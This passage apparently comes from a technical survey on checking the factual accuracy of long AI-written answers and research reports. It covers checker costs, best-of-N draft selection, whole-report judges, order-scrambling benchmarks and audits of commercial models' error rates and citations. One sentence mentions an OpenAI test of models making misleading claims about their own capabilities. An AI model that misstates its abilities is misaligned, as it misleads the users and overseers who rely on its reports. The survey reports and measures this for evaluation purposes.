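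Writing an article cost 1.45 cents on average and checking it cost 17.86 cents, about 12 times as much. Searches made up 11.46 cents of the checking cost, or roughly two thirds. The ratio of checking cost to writing cost ranged from 3.6 for articles by Gemini 3.1 Pro to 169 for articles by Grok 4.1 Fast, and it exceeded 100 only for the two models with the lowest writing costs. The ratio varied mostly because writing costs varied, while checking cost between 15 and 22 cents for every model. The token costs are estimates from the length of the agent's transcripts and may be too low, because an agent usually rereads its earlier steps each time it acts.

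At 2.5 cents per search, 11.46 cents pays for four to five searches, so the agent made about one search for every two to four claims. VERISCORE makes one search per claim. At the same prices, its 33 searches and 334,000 input tokens would cost about $1.87 per answer, or nearly 6 cents per claim, compared with 1 to 2 cents for the agent. Even 6 cents is about half what Min and colleagues paid freelancers per claim, the rate behind the argument that SAFE is much cheaper than people. Nobody has compared the agent and VERISCORE on the same answers, so it isn't known whether the cheaper agent checks claims as well.

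### Checking eight drafts, then sixteen

No experiment has measured the following totals, which are estimated from the search and token counts in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* and the prices from Huang and colleagues. Checking eight drafts with VERISCORE would take about 260 searches, which cost $6.50, and 2.7 million input tokens, which cost $8. Output tokens would add about 40 cents, for a total of roughly $15. Writing the eight drafts might cost 12 cents.

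The best-of-N formula from the theory section gives the expected benefit. The table uses the same assumed values as before, a correlation of 0.5 between score and true precision and a standard deviation of 5 percentage points between drafts.

| Drafts | Cost of checking | Expected gain in true precision | Cost per additional point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $3.70 | 1.4 points | $3 |
| 4 | $7.50 | 2.6 points | $3 |
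| 8 | $15 | 3.6 points | $8 |
| 16 | $30 | 4.4 points | $17 |

The last column compares each row with the one above it, and the first row with a single unchecked draft. Going from 8 to 16 drafts doubles the cost and adds less than one point. The first $3.70 could be cheap for a report that a company will publish, but would be far too much for a casual question to a chatbot.

Lower prices would reduce the totals, but the cost of each extra point would still rise steeply as the number of drafts grew. In *FIRE*, Xie, Xing and colleagues (2024) paid about a tenth of a cent per search. At that price, the searches for eight drafts would cost 26 cents and the total would fall to just under $9, nearly all of it for input tokens. A cheaper judge model would cut most of the remaining cost.

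### One pass instead of sixty calls

The most direct way to cut costs is to make fewer calls. VERIFASTSCORE searches once per sentence instead of once per claim. It then gives the whole answer and all the search snippets to a version of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned to list the claims and their verdicts in one pass. Rajendhran and colleagues trained it on about 9,000 answers that VERISCORE had labelled and tested it on long answers averaging about 370 tokens.

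The number of paid searches fell by 39%. The average time for model calls fell from 83.0 to 9.5 seconds, and average search time fell from 21.4 to 13.5 seconds. Rajendhran and colleagues report that the system is 6.6 times faster overall, but these average times give a factor of 4.5. The 6.6 figure may be an average of the speed-ups for individual answers.

The fast version's scores correlated at 0.80 with VERISCORE's, and at 0.94 when averaged by model across 12 models. Agreement on single claims was weaker. Of the claims VERISCORE extracted, the fast version gave the same verdict on 66%, gave a different one on 18%, and missed 15%. It learned from VERISCORE's verdicts, including the mistaken ones. Without such training, GPT-4o with three worked examples in its prompt reached a correlation of only 0.33 on the same task and found no claims in about 29% of the answers.

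A faster but less accurate checker can still gain more per dollar. Suppose the fast checker's only information about true precision is what it shares with VERISCORE. Its correlation with true precision is then 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. At the prices above, checking eight drafts with it would cost about $4 and gain about 2.8 points, while checking four drafts with VERISCORE would cost $7.50 and gain 2.6. The weak point of this calculation is the 0.8 correlation, which Rajendhran and colleagues measured across answers to many different questions. The correlation among drafts of one answer could be much lower.

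### Searching only when the model is unsure

SAFE runs five searches for every claim, while FIRE lets the model decide after each step whether to give a verdict or write another query. The model can also give a verdict without searching. Xie and colleagues tested FIRE on 559 single claims from three datasets, not on whole answers. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, FIRE's language model costs were 7.6 times lower than the average of the other systems, and its search costs were 16.5 times lower.

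SAFE was the cheapest of those other systems, so it is a stricter comparison. FIRE's model costs for all 559 claims were about a third of SAFE's, at 14 cents instead of 43. Its search costs were 20 cents instead of $2.93. At the price Xie and colleagues paid, that is about one search for every three claims instead of five searches per claim. FIRE lost little accuracy, as it was worse than SAFE at detecting false claims in one dataset and better in the other two.

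Most of the saving comes from relying on what the model learned in training, as FaStfact does when it labels claims without a search. Removing search from FIRE altogether lowered the F1 score on false claims by only 5 to 10 points, which suggests that GPT-4o-mini's training had already covered most of the subjects. Verdicts reached without a search would be much less reliable for claims about a town council's latest budget. If the model had low confidence in those verdicts, FIRE would search more and save less.

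Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenFC*, trained Qwen3-8B to choose its own searches. The model first learned from 4,361 successful checks in which a stronger model had reviewed each step after the first. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for correct verdicts, with a small bonus for using few tool calls (searches or page visits). Only attempts with more than three calls could earn the bonus, so that the model wasn't rewarded for giving up early. The bonus halved for every two calls beyond the shortest correct attempt at the same claim.

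The table gives average results on single claims from six fact-checking datasets. Each system could make up to 30 calls.

| System | Tool calls per claim | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B without this training | 2.3 | 50.6% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch, 30 billion parameters | 8.9 | 52.4% |
| MiroThink, 30 billion parameters | 17.5 | 60.5% |
| OpenFC | 9.1 | 70.4% |

More calls did not mean higher accuracy here, since OpenFC made half as many as MiroThink and did much better. Reinforcement learning cut the share of exactly repeated searches and page visits from 8.3% to 0.2% on one of the datasets. Part of OpenFC's lead comes from having trained on claims from three of the six datasets. On the other three, OpenFC averaged 57% and MiroThink 50%.

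Nine calls per claim is reasonable for a disputed political claim but far too many for every sentence in a report. About seven of the nine are searches, so an answer with 33 claims would need around 220 searches, compared with VERISCORE's 33. A trained searcher of this kind makes more sense for the few claims that remain undecided after a first check that uses few calls.

### Ranking drafts before checking them

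A system that writes 16 drafts doesn't have to check all of them. Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci (2026), in *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify*, studied how to divide a budget between writing answers and verifying them, when a cheap model can give each answer a rough score first. Their algorithm works like this:

1. Write a few answers and give each a cheap score.
2. Verify the highest-scoring ones, and stop as soon as one passes.
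3. If none passes, double the budget, write more answers, add them to those not yet verified, and repeat.

If the system knew how likely an answer with each score was to pass, the cheapest policy would be to verify an answer only if its chance h exceeded a threshold t. With a cost g for writing and scoring one answer, and v for verifying one, the threshold is the solution of

v × (average of max(h − t, 0)) = t × g

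and the expected cost of finding a correct answer is v / t. For example, let g be 1 cent and v 20 cents. Half of the answers get a high score and pass 40% of the time, while the rest get a low score and pass 5% of the time. Then t is about 0.36, so the system should verify only the high-scoring half, at an expected cost of 55 cents. Verifying every answer would cost 93 cents. The algorithm doesn't know these chances, but Dughmi and colleagues prove that its expected cost is at most 154 times the ideal one, as long as a higher score never means a lower chance of passing.

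It performed much better in practice than that bound suggests. The tests compared it with fixed policies, which write the same number of answers and verify the same number for every problem. They used competition mathematics and programming problems for which at least one sampled answer was correct. To solve every problem, the lowest-cost fixed policy cost 2.9 times as much on mathematics and 5.5 times as much on programming. At equal cost, the best fixed policy succeeded in 74.4% of trials on mathematics and 88% on programming.

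The algorithm stops at the first answer that passes, so it needs a verifier that passes or fails each one. A claim checker gives a long answer a score, which provides no obvious stopping point. The algorithm's ranking step can still be used, however. If a cheap score correlated at 0.3 with true precision and its errors were independent of VERISCORE's, picking the top four of 16 drafts by that score would gain about 1.8 points on average. Choosing among those four with VERISCORE would add about 2.4, for a total of about 4.2 points. Checking all 16 with VERISCORE would gain 4.4 points but require four times as many VERISCORE checks.

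The first-stage score could come from the model that *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* uses to judge claims without a search. Its 14-billion-parameter version correctly distinguished supported claims from refuted ones 83% of the time on a test set with equal numbers of each. But this model and the full checker might both accept the same plausible errors, in which case the second stage would add less than the calculation assumes.

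### Matching the check to the answer

*BudgetVerify* (Jenq and Shen, 2026) generates only one answer per question and varies how thoroughly it checks that answer. The lowest of its three tiers returns the answer unchecked. The middle tier asks the model to look for obvious slips, such as a miscopied number. The highest tier solves the problem again from the source documents, computes the result with a calculator, and compares it with the original answer.

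A small classifier picks the tier from information available before any check, such as the length of the question, the size of the table, and the model's stated confidence. Jenq and Shen trained it by running all three tiers on past questions and labelling each with the tier that had the highest value of

(1 if the final answer is correct, otherwise 0) − λ × cost

A larger λ makes the system use fewer resources. Six models were tested with 26 values of λ on FinQA, a set of questions, mostly requiring calculation, about companies' financial reports.

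With all six models, the first extra spending on checks improved accuracy substantially, and further spending improved it less and less. The classifier could approach the accuracy of always using the highest tier at a lower cost. In some settings it matched or exceeded that accuracy, because a thorough check sometimes changes a right answer to a wrong one. A similar method for a long report would choose a tier for each claim, such as a full search for the cause of a bridge collapse and a quick check for its date. Jenq and Shen did not test this, and claims in a report rarely come with known answers for training the classifier.

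### Where the returns flatten

The returns from searching can flatten after the first search for a claim, or even before it. When Xie and colleagues required FIRE to search at least once for each of 631 claims, the search cost nearly doubled, from 44 to 83 cents. The F1 score on false claims stayed at 0.67, and the score on true claims slipped from 0.87 to 0.86. Requiring at least two searches lowered both scores further. Stopping when two consecutive queries or sets of results were nearly identical cut the cost to 29 cents without hurting performance. OpenFC's results suggest that harder claims can benefit from more searching, but the elaborate search procedures that Pavlíček and colleagues tried multiplied the number of calls without consistently improving results.

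Using a bigger judge also brought little improvement for the money. On those 631 claims, OpenAI's o1-preview cost about 766 times as much as GPT-4o-mini in model fees and raised the two F1 scores by one and two points. Both models are old, and a modern small model would probably do better than either, but the comparison suggests that the most expensive judge may not be worth its price on easy claims.

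Returns diminish more slowly when checking more claims per draft. The table estimates these returns for eight drafts of 30 claims each, using the hypothetical checker from the theory section. The system checks a random selection of claims in each draft. Earlier calculations rounded the correlation in the last row to 0.5.

| Claims checked per draft | Correlation with true precision | Expected gain |
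|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.20 | 1.4 points |
| 10 | 0.28 | 2.0 points |
| 20 | 0.41 | 2.9 points |
| 30 | 0.52 | 3.7 points |

The first five claims checked give the largest gain per check, but going from 20 to 30 claims gains nearly as much as going from 10 to 20. With a budget of 120 verdicts, checking four drafts completely gains slightly more (2.7 points) than checking half of each of eight drafts (2.5 points). Checking most of the claims matters even more when a system passes or fails a single report, since the predictive value of a pass falls quickly when the checked share is small.

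Returns diminish most predictably as the number of drafts increases. In the price example, four drafts seem like a sensible limit unless errors would have serious consequences. A few more could be worthwhile if the system merges the drafts instead of choosing one.

Further rounds of checking and revision lose value fastest on long answers, where a second round mostly rejects claims that were right. Each round also costs as much as the first if the system checks the whole text again. If a revision changes six of 33 claims, rechecking only those six would cost about 34 cents instead of $1.87. This is safe only if the rest of the text is unchanged, which a simple program can confirm by comparing the two versions. Some errors remain after any check. When Jenq and Shen sorted 1,500 FinQA questions, every model had wrong answers that no tier could fix.

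## Studies of overall quality: what claim scores miss

A higher claim score helps readers only if it comes with the qualities they want in an answer. To identify those qualities, researchers show people two answers to the same question and ask which is better and why. They can then score the same pairs automatically and count how often the higher-scoring answer is the one people preferred.

### Why experts prefer one answer to another

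Xu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, hired experts in seven fields, including biology, law and history. The experts compared answers that Reddit users or GPT-3 had written to questions from Reddit, and wrote a paragraph justifying each choice. Xu and colleagues then analysed 50 of these paragraphs and 50 justifications by crowd workers from an earlier study.

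The experts mentioned factual accuracy more than anything else, in 36 of the 50 paragraphs, while the crowd workers mentioned it in 20. But the most common deciding reason in both groups was that an answer was easy to understand. Completeness decided 12 of the experts' choices and 6 of the crowd workers'. One expert preferred an answer about why people go bald on top of the head because it gave both hormonal and environmental causes, while the other answer gave a single theory. The expert added that both answers had left out genetics, which checking the claims they did make would not reveal.

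Xu and colleagues also tested 12 automatic metrics. One, QAFactEval, compares an answer with evidence documents. On pairs of one human and one model answer, it picked the answer that people considered more factual 69% of the time, but the one they preferred overall only 50% of the time, no better than guessing. The metric is old and doesn't split answers into claims, so a modern claim checker might do better. On the experts' own pairs, choosing the longer answer matched their preference 68% of the time.

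Fan, Ling and colleagues (2024), in *LFQA-E*, built a larger test with 7,323 comparisons in English and Chinese. They supplied a reference answer for each question and allowed ties. None of the 17 automatic methods they tested did as well as people. The best in the main test, OpenAI's o1-mini, agreed with the human labels on 60.9% of comparisons. Judge models rarely recognised ties. The best found 9.2% of the ties in English and 14.6% of those in Chinese.

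Fan and colleagues' annotators picked out the key information in the reference and looked for it in each answer, so the labels in LFQA-E mostly reflect accuracy and completeness. They provide little evidence about clarity or about whether an answer suits the person who asked. The study also did not test a claim checker.

### Faults that leave the claims true

Suppose a town council asks an AI system whether to repair or replace an old footbridge. The system correctly reports that a repair would cost £200,000 and last ten years, and that a new bridge would cost £500,000 and last fifty. It then recommends the repair on the grounds that this is cheaper in the long run. But the repair costs £20,000 per year of use and the new bridge only £10,000, so the new bridge is cheaper in the long run.

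A checker that skips advice, as VERISCORE does, would ignore the recommendation. It might extract the claim that the repair is cheaper in the long run, but a search would probably find no page about that, so the checker would mark the claim "not supported". It would probably do the same for a report that had done the sum correctly, and both reports would then have a factual precision of 4/5.

Other faults would not lower the score at all:

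- The report never mentions that the river authority has banned decks as low as the present one, which rules out a repair.
- It does mention the ban, but in a footnote after six pages on the bridge's history.
- It explains the ban in a 70-word sentence full of undefined terms.
- It suits a structural engineer, but the people who have to vote on it are not engineers.

Finally, claim scores don't reflect differences in what readers value. In Xu and colleagues' study, crowd workers tended to favour short, specific answers, while experts put more weight on completeness. The same answer could be good for one group and poor for the other, but its claim score wouldn't change.

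Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, observed that research systems stray off topic more often than they invent things. The benchmark they studied, ScholarQA-CS2, therefore measures the share of paragraphs that address the question, so filler claims would lower the score.

### A false story made of true statements

Order can matter as much as content. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, tested this with a benchmark called MontageLie. They started with 1,303 television transcripts and literary texts, each with a correct summary, and turned each summary into false ones:

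1. A model splits the summary into events, in the order in which they happened.
2. A program shuffles the events.
3. A model writes a new story by adding one event at a time, as if each had happened after the one before.

In one example, Mike was violent towards Amy, and she then left him and went out with John. The false version describes only events that happened, but it puts her going out with John first, so that this seems to have provoked the violence.

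Zheng and colleagues measured the shuffling by the share of event pairs in the wrong order. A story with five events has ten pairs, so swapping two neighbouring events gives 0.1. The false summaries that were easiest to detect had a share of 0.80 to 0.90, and the hardest had 0.05 to 0.15. The table gives each checker's AUROC for telling true summaries from false ones (0.50 is no better than guessing).

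| Checker | What it judges | Easiest lies | Hardest lies | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACTSCORE with GPT-4o-mini | Single facts | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| AlignScore | Sentences | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3-32B | Whole text | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Whole text | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.64 |

FACTSCORE did no better than guessing, although the same model did somewhat better when it read the whole text. A stronger model would probably detect more of the lies when it reads the whole story, but it would not help much with single facts, because splitting the story into facts removes their order before the model reads them.

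Zheng and colleagues' checker, DoveScore, separates events from descriptions and checks the order of the events against the source. They report that it beats earlier text-splitting methods by more than 8%. That would put its score at roughly 0.61 to 0.65, about level with GPT-4o-mini reading the whole text. These lies are deliberate, and ordinary answers may rarely scramble events so badly. But an accident report or a medical history can mislead even if only one pair of events is in the wrong order.

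### Measuring reports on more than their facts

Benchmarks for research reports now measure many of these other qualities. *CompareDR* has 1,099 criteria for 40 research tasks, all reviewed by people:

| What the criteria concern | Number of criteria | Weight in the total score |
|---|---|---|
| Doing what the question asked | 669 | 30% |
| Evidence | 144 | 30% |
| Reasoning and synthesis | 165 | 20% |
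| Readability | 121 | 20% |

Evidence accounts for 13% of the criteria and 30% of the score, which suggests that most of what the reviewers wanted from a report was something other than evidence. Neither figure measures how much of a report's text consists of checkable claims.

The same project tested whether quality can change while the facts stay the same. An AI model rewrote each of 40 reports three times: once to make it better, once to make it worse and once to keep it equally good. The editing plans mostly changed the analysis, qualifications and presentation, and kept the facts and topics. People confirmed the intended result for all 120 versions. A claim score should barely distinguish the versions, although the experiment did not measure claim scores.

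*DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) combines a judge model with a claim check of the whole report. For each of 50 tasks, the judge rates a report on 101 fixed items, using an expert's notes on what a good report on that subject should contain. The claim check sorts the report's claims into six types. It checks claims that have their own citation or whose source appears elsewhere in the report, and leaves out structural statements, unverifiable statements and claims with no identifiable support.

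When a claim has no citation, a model identifies the earlier sentences it depends on, and the checker uses the sources cited there. For example, if a report cites an engineering study for the twisting of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge and later says that "this motion" destroyed the bridge, the checker would test the later sentence against the same study. The whole evaluation costs about $0.50 to $1 per report.

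The table shows some of the results, on a scale where 10 is best. The information integrity score comes from the claim check, and the mean covers seven dimensions, four of which are not shown.

| System | Fulfils the request | Sound analysis | Information integrity | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, reasoning without search | 5.57 | 6.18 | 2.11 | 5.88 |
| GPT-5, reasoning with search | 5.57 | 6.08 | 5.63 | 6.67 |
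| OpenAI's deep research system | 4.67 | 5.29 | 7.14 | 6.49 |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning with search | 4.05 | 4.34 | 5.22 | 5.52 |

Leaving sources aside, reasoning models without search tended to write the best reports. Han and colleagues suggest that material from many sources can blur a report's argument. These models' low integrity scores don't show that their claims were false, because the check relies on the pages a report cites, and a model that can't search has trouble citing pages that support its claims.

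### How closely factual scores track quality

In a rough calculation from the published DEER scores, information integrity correlated at −0.08 with fulfilling the request and 0.07 with sound analysis across the eight systems that used search. With only eight systems, a moderate true correlation in either direction could easily produce figures this close to zero.

In CompareDR, by contrast, the evidence score correlates strongly with other scores across nine systems, at 0.92 with doing what the question asked and 0.97 with reasoning. This may be because its systems vary more in ability, with total scores from 38 to 83 out of 100, and a strong system tends to be better at everything. One judge model also produced all the scores, so a good general impression may have raised every one of them. DEER's integrity score comes from a separate check of individual claims, so it probably better reflects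 what a claim checker measures.

Neither calculation compares individual answers, which a system must do when it chooses among drafts. Hwang and colleagues did both. Five experts ranked reports from six systems, three reports at a time, and spent 45 to 50 minutes on each set. The researchers compared these rankings with ScholarQA-CS2's automatic score, which averages four parts: coverage of required points, relevance, and two measures of whether citations support the claims.

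Agreement was measured with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings match and 0 if they are unrelated. Tau was 0.40 for the systems' average scores but only 0.25 for individual reports. On comparisons where the experts agreed with one another, it rose to 0.60 and 0.36, respectively. The experts agreed only 55% of the time, which limits how closely any score could match their judgments.

If score and quality were jointly normal, as the best-of-N formula assumes, a tau of 0.25 would correspond to a Pearson correlation of about 0.38. Selecting by this score would then give a little over a third of the gain from selecting by a perfect one. The share is probably lower for drafts from one model, which differ less than reports from different systems do. A score based only on claim verdicts would also lack this score's measures of coverage and relevance.

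### Lists of required points

A list of points that a good answer should contain gives a checker a way to detect omissions. The reference facts used to measure coverage in VERIFACT's benchmark serve the same purpose. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *An Efficient Rubric-Based Generative Verifier for Search-Augmented LLMs*, build the lists automatically:

1. Software searches for passages relevant to the question.
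2. A model uses each passage to write new queries, for example by changing a name, a date or a condition, and the search continues until it finds nothing new.
3. The model extracts short factual points from the passages, removes irrelevant ones and merges duplicates.
4. It labels each point vital (weight 1) or useful (weight 0.5).
5. A small model, Search-Gen-V, labels each point as present in the answer (1), partly present (0.5) or absent (0).

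The score is the weighted average of these labels. Suppose the list for the Tacoma Narrows question has two vital points and one useful point. The vital points are that the side girders caught the wind and that a steady wind fed a twisting motion, and the useful point is the wind speed. An answer that covers the girders and the wind speed but not the twisting scores (1 + 0 + 0.5) / 2.5 = 0.6, even if its factual precision is 1.0. An answer that gives only the date of the collapse, the state and the state's capital scores 0.

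On 119 research reports, this score correlated at 0.7 with comprehensiveness grades from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both methods are automatic, so this doesn't show that the score agrees with readers' judgments. Building one list also took an average of one to two hours, which is acceptable for a fixed set of test questions but too slow for someone waiting for an answer. The score also ignores errors, so an answer with all three points and ten false statements would score 1.0.

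Lists written by experts cost more but seem to be worth it. Han and colleagues compared five judge models with experts on 45 reports. When the judges used only the 101 fixed items, their scores had an average correlation of 0.62 with the experts' scores, no better than the 0.64 they reached when asked for an overall grade. Adding the expert's notes for each task to the fixed items raised the correlation to 0.75, close to the 0.81 between the experts themselves.

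### Judges that read the whole report

A judge model that reads complete reports can respond to their order, argument and clarity. In *DeepResearch RewardBench*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) measured how often such judges pick the best report from 331 sets, each containing two to four reports on the same question. The reports in each set differed in length by at most about 10%, so a judge could not succeed by choosing the longest.

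| Judge | Best of 2 | Best of 3 | Best of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82% | 91% | 81% |
| Qwen3-235B | 81% | 85% | 79% |
| GPT-4.1 | 92% | 60% | 58% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, trained to give scores | 66% | 70% | 73% |
| Guessing | 50% | 33% | 25% |

The last column is imprecise because it is based on only 33 sets of four reports. The "best" report in each set was the one that other models, following detailed criteria, scored highest. Reviewers with doctoral training then removed the sets on which they completely disagreed. Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied many of the labels, which may have helped the smaller model in the same family.

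Judges were on average 25 to 28 percentage points less accurate when they graded each report separately than when they saw the reports side by side, because most grades were 80 or 85 and many reports tied. CompareDR found a similar effect with its rewritten reports, where side-by-side comparison identified 80% of the improved versions and grading each report alone against the same criteria identified 15%.

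Comparing drafts is also cheap. A knockout among eight drafts takes seven comparisons, or 14 if the judge sees each pair in both orders. With 5,000-token drafts, 14 comparisons take about 140,000 input tokens, which would cost 42 cents at the prices used earlier, not counting the judge's reasoning. Checking every claim in eight drafts came to about $15.

These judges have their own faults. Reordering the reports changed the judges' accuracy by up to 7 points. Liu and colleagues examined 52 wrong choices by hand, and in 63.5% of them the judge had relied on qualities that the criteria for that question did not reward. Less often, the judge treated true facts as invented because it lacked the relevant knowledge, overlooked missing or invented references, or mistook tables and headings for depth.

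### Combining the methods

Claim checks can catch some faults that whole-report judges overlook. One CompareDR report on removing alcohol from wine cited a study for the operating temperatures of a machine called a spinning cone column, but the study was about a different process with no moving parts. A judge that read only the report could not have detected this. When the claim check revealed the error, the report's score on the relevant criterion fell from 4 to 3 out of 5.

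Yet such checks did not help predict which report a human reviewer preferred. The CompareDR evaluator agreed with the reviewer on 69 of 80 pairs, whether or not its final judgments used the results of the checks. A judge that only read both reports agreed on 67. One explanation is that a reader who doesn't open the sources can't reward a report for citing them correctly. If so, preferences are a poor test of accuracy. These preferences also came from a single reviewer. The checks made mistakes too, such as lowering scores because a source was inaccessible.

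In the DEER results, averaging the different scores let good prose make up for claims that readers could not trace. GPT-5 without search scored only 2.11 for information integrity, but its mean was higher than that of Qwen3-235B with search, which scored 5.22 for integrity. For someone who needs to rely on the facts, a minimum standard for them would be more useful than an average.

It is cheaper to compare whole drafts first, then check the winner's claims and correct those that the evidence contradicts. With VERISCORE, this would cost about $2.30 for eight drafts, plus the judge's reasoning and the rewrite. However, the comparison may favour a fluent draft whose central claim is false. Correcting that claim would also mean changing the argument built on it, and one of the rejected drafts may then be a better starting point.

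## Audits of systems in use

Most of the experiments so far used research prototypes, small models or questions written for the experiments. Audits apply claim checking to commercial models and products. Developers audit their own models, and outside researchers give the products questions or recordings and check the output.

### How OpenAI grades ChatGPT's answers

Developers publish system cards, documents about a model's safety and limits, when they release it. In OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company describes its own claim checker, a judge model with web access. It ran this grader on answers to prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. A chart in the card, OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, gives the results:

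| Model | Incorrect claims | Answers with a major error | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3, its predecessor | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-5 without thinking | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o, its predecessor | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

The last column matters because a model can make fewer errors by saying less. The figures imply that GPT-5 with thinking made about 0.8 fewer incorrect claims per answer than o3, but also 0.5 fewer correct ones. GPT-5 without thinking made about 0.4 fewer incorrect claims than GPT-4o but also 0.9 fewer correct ones, which is a much less obvious improvement.

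To validate the grader, OpenAI had people judge the claims it had extracted, and they agreed with it on 75%. Staff who inspected the disagreements found the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people did. Like the review of SAFE, this check can't reveal mistakes that the grader and the people both made. The 75% is hard to reconcile with the table. If the grader rejects about one claim in ten and disagrees with people on one in four, then out of every 100 claims, people must have rejected at least 15 that the grader accepted. Either most of those rejections were wrong, or the validation sample contained many more errors than ordinary answers do. OpenAI did not describe the sample.

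The gap between two models also depends on the questions. On prompts from LongFact and FACTSCORE, GPT-5 with thinking made less than a fifth as many errors as o3. The grader was o3, so any bias should have been in o3's favour. But on SimpleQA's short questions, without search, GPT-5 with thinking was wrong 40% of the time and o3 46%.

A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) compared two new ChatGPT models with GPT-5.5 Instant on three deliberately difficult sets of prompts:

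- conversations that depend heavily on facts
- conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model
- difficult medical, legal and financial questions.

GPT-5.6 Sol reduced factual error rates by roughly 60% on all three. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna reduced them by over 60% on the medical, legal and financial questions but by only about 30% on the others. OpenAI warns that the rates do not measure how often errors occur in ordinary use.

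OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) covers only conversations in which users had flagged an error. It measures whether an answer repeats the flagged error and whether it contains any error at all. Astra did substantially better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both measures, especially at low reasoning settings.

### What a developer's own figures can show

When the same grader judges two models' answers to the same prompts, a comparison of their scores is more informative than either score alone. If the grader misses half of each model's errors, both measured error rates are half the true rates, but their ratio stays the same.

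The published 65% reduction in error rate from o3 to GPT-5 is too large if the grader missed a larger share of GPT-5's errors than of o3's. For example, if the grader never rejected a true claim, and caught 80% of o3's errors but only 50% of GPT-5's, the true error rates would be about 16% and 9%, a reduction of 43%. Outsiders can't test for this without the answers and the grader's verdicts.

Prompts that users flagged are a useful record of harm, but they put the older models at a disadvantage. A new model that failed just as often, but on different questions, would look better on a set built from its predecessors' failures. This can't explain all of GPT-5.6 Sol's improvement, because it did equally well on the more general prompts. The Astra card has no set of more general prompts.

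Counting answers that contain any error also favours short answers, as does the binary training reward described earlier. The 2025 chart's count of correct claims guards against this, but the two measures in the Astra card do not.

Small error rates are also sensitive to how a developer runs the test. OpenAI's announcement post, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives error rates of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol on an "internal hallucination benchmark". According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, the figures changed to 2% and 9.4% within hours of publication, then returned to the original values by the next day. Sol's error rate was 2.9 times Astra's in the original figures and 4.7 times in the changed ones. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact version of the model and the run, and variation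 of that size is comparable to Astra's entire error rate.

Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy complained that the system card did not even give the number of test items. The benchmark also probably doesn't measure factual accuracy, because OpenAI lists it under alignment and the post describes a test of models' misleading claims about their own capabilities, on which Astra did three times better than Sol. So the 4.2% shouldn't be compared with GPT-5's 4.5%, although both look like hallucination rates.

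### Adjusting health scores for length

OpenAI corrects for length in another set of tests. HealthBench grades answers to health questions against lists of criteria, so a longer answer has more chances to meet them. The company therefore adjusts each score:

adjusted score = raw score − c × (length − 2,000) / 500

Length is measured in characters, and answers shorter than 2,000 characters gain points. The constant c is 2.99 points for HealthBench, 3.92 for its hard subset, 1.47 for HealthBench Professional (questions from clinicians' work) and 0.20 for HealthBench Consensus. OpenAI estimated c by running several of its own models at different verbosity settings, and it applies the same correction to Anthropic's models.

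The correction can change which model scores higher. In the Astra card, GPT-5.5 has a raw HealthBench score of 58.4 with answers averaging 2,313 characters, and GPT-5.6 Sol has 55.6 with 1,764. After the correction, Sol leads 57.0 to 56.5. If c were half as large, GPT-5.5 would still lead, about 57.5 to 56.3. Like K in F1@K, c determines how much length affects the score, and another developer could reasonably choose a different value. But OpenAI publishes the raw scores and average lengths, so readers can try other values.

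### Do the cited pages support the text?

Outsiders can't rerun OpenAI's tests on its private conversations, but they can open the pages that a report cites. *DeepTRACE* audits public answer engines this way. *Cited but Not Verified* tests 14 models the same way on 130 research questions, but it runs them in its own search agent, so the results apply to the models, not to finished products.

A program pairs each sentence with its citations. If a citation stands at the end of a passage, the program applies it to all the uncited sentences before it. The software then opens the page, and a judge model decides whether the page is on the same topic and whether it supports the sentence. These are the results for five of the models, most of which have since been superseded:

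| Model | Link opens | Page is relevant | Page supports the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

A reader who clicks a few links and finds working pages on the right subject would therefore learn little about whether the sentences are supported. But the figures in the last column are probably too low. A citation meant for one sentence may be counted as failing to support three others, and a sentence that combines two pages can fail when checked against each page separately. The relevance judge was given at most 5,000 characters of each page. If the support judge had the same limit, which is unclear, it would have missed evidence further down. The researchers calibrated the support judge by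 reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts but give no agreement rate.

*Cited but Not Verified* also varied how many tool calls the agent could make. As the limit rose from 2 to 150 calls, support fell from 78.6% to 16.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 80.0% to 57.9% for Claude Opus 4.6. Links and relevance hardly changed. The paper attributes the fall in support to information overload. Agents with more sources may also write more sentences that combine several of them, which the pairing method penalises. GPT-5.4's drop from 78.6% to 45.9% between 2 and 10 calls seems too abrupt for overload alone to explain.

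### Where research agents go wrong

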